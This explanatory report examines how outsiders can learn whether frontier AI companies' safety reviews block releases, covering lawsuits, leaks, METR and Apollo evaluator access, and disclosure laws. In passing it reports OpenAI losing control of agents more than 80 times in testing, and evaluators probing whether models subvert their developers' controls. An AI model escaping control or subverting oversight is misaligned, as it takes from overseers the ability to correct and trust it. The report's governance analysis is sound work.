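Sworn testimony is the strongest evidence because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions. In court, Kolter answered a question he had refused to answer for a journalist six months earlier. But witnesses answer only what lawyers ask, and Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, had little reason to ask about reviews that had gone well. Testimony also covers only companies that somebody has sued. Outsiders know far more about OpenAI's sign-offs than about Google DeepMind's or Meta's, and the lawsuits may explain this better than any difference in conduct.

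California's suit against OpenAI may bring out more documents, but so far its claims are allegations that no court has ruled on. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. The state also argues that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI lacks transparency, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had found the same problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

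Leaked documents record what somebody wrote at the time, so they do not depend on memory. But the leaker chooses which documents to release, and the author may have been arguing for one side, as Sutskever was in his memo against Altman.

Anonymous staff can describe events within weeks, but readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw, and GPT-4o's testers disagreed about whether they had finished testing. These accounts also overrepresent cases where safety sign-off failed, because the staff who talk to reporters are mostly those who were overruled.

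Staff can risk their jobs by speaking to outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He argues that the firings could discourage others, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

Companies know the most about their own holds and also benefit most from looking careful. Their statements are most reliable when they are embarrassing, as when Microsoft corrected its denial about India. Their claims of good practice can mislead even when accurate. OpenAI writes that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before deployment. Yet its GPT-4o system card says that METR and Apollo assessed that model after the text version was released. Both statements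 can be true, since OpenAI did not claim that every model was evaluated this way, but someone who read only the first would probably get the wrong impression of GPT-4o.

A company that announces a hold usually also decides when to end it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both the problems that led the company to halt outside cyber evaluations and the new practices under which it resumed them.

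Outside evaluators have less to gain from a company's good reputation, but they need its permission to see anything. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has still contradicted them in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR (2026) said in a May review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR wrote that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

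Readers cannot check the November finding. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other developers is a real safety argument, but it would also justify hiding almost anything about how a company trains its models.

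The redactions matter for sign-offs because Anthropic's RSP has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If she is right, a company rule should already have taken effect. Anthropic has promised its own report on where it stands against the policy, but without the redacted evidence outsiders won't be able to test its reading or Cotra's.

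### Cases that leave no trace

If a company drops a model before setting a release date, it has nothing to announce, whether its reviewers found a danger or the model was weak. Faults that engineers fix during development also leave no public trace.

METR's November report offered a rare look at unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the report covered three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and one from 2022. One of the 2026 models may since have gone on sale under a public name, and the 2022 model may be an early Claude. It is not publicly known whether a reviewer objected to any of them.

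When objections stay inside a company, outsiders can't see the cases in which a reviewer was right but had no effect. They often don't know what an overruled reviewer is allowed to do next. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic received the highest grade in the index, a C+ (2.3 out of 4.3), but the grades cover many company practices and don't measure how often reviewers get their way.

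Because of these gaps, nobody can calculate the share of releases that safety reviews have blocked. Suppose Northlight and an invented rival, Southmoor, have each released eight models on schedule and announced two delays for safety. To outsiders, each company would seem to have delayed two of ten planned releases, or 20 per cent.

Northlight's reviewers also stopped six models before anyone had set a release date, so they held back 8 of 16 models in total. At Southmoor, late servers caused both delays, and managers overruled reviewers who objected to five of the eight models that came out on time. Southmoor's reviewers therefore held back none of its ten models. The public record is identical for the two companies.

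To tell how often safety reviews have blocked or delayed releases, an outsider would need a list of every model that went to review, along with what the reviewers advised and what the company did.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

| Rule | What the company discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public |
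| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk, and critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Its safety framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Its full safety framework, and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office |
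| White House accord | Reports from its safety teams and auditors | A committee of its own board |

None of these rules expressly requires a company to report that a reviewer refused a sign-off or that an executive overruled one.

SB 53 is the most detailed of the American laws in force. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the four duties shown in the table. A reviewer's refusal to sign off is not a critical safety incident, which is an event such as a death caused by a model that has escaped control. A company that releases a model over an objection must summarise its risk assessment but need not mention the objection.

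SB 53 gives some reviewers another route by protecting employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that they reasonably believe the company has created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or broken the law. This would probably protect a tester whom managers overruled about a model's hacking ability, but probably not one who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o too flattering, because flattery is unlikely to cause harm on the scale that the law treats as catastrophic.

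The EU code comes closest to requiring an account of a disputed approval. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code does not specifically ask about internal objections, but an honest report would mention a serious one. The report is due when a model goes on the European market, so a company may never file one for a model it cancels. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

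The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. It is voluntary, and President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to name an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports" from these teams (accord text quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

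Under the accord, an overruled objection might reach a company's directors but not the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not require companies to use the same auditor or testing method, so two companies could report clean audits after very different checks.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Anthropic gives outsiders the most access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

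METR is also allowed to tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its 2025 review of gpt-oss, when OpenAI had to approve the text. Other evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

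Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the agreements it signed in November are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold evidence for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

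OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff could matter most for sign-offs. If an employee tells Apollo that managers released a model against her advice, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not necessarily that it was an overruled objection.

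The other three agreements with OpenAI are also limited. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro reported, though it will publish some findings. thezvi objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may find problems OpenAI missed, but they are not auditing its sign-offs. OpenAI calls this a first phase.

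No evaluator is publicly known to have confirmed a hold at either company. Confirming one would require internal records showing that a safety finding changed a planned release. METR may be able to get such records at Anthropic. It was already working there before November, when Anthropic says it would otherwise have begun pretraining its next model. At OpenAI, Transluce has a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027, and may learn then how test results affect release decisions.
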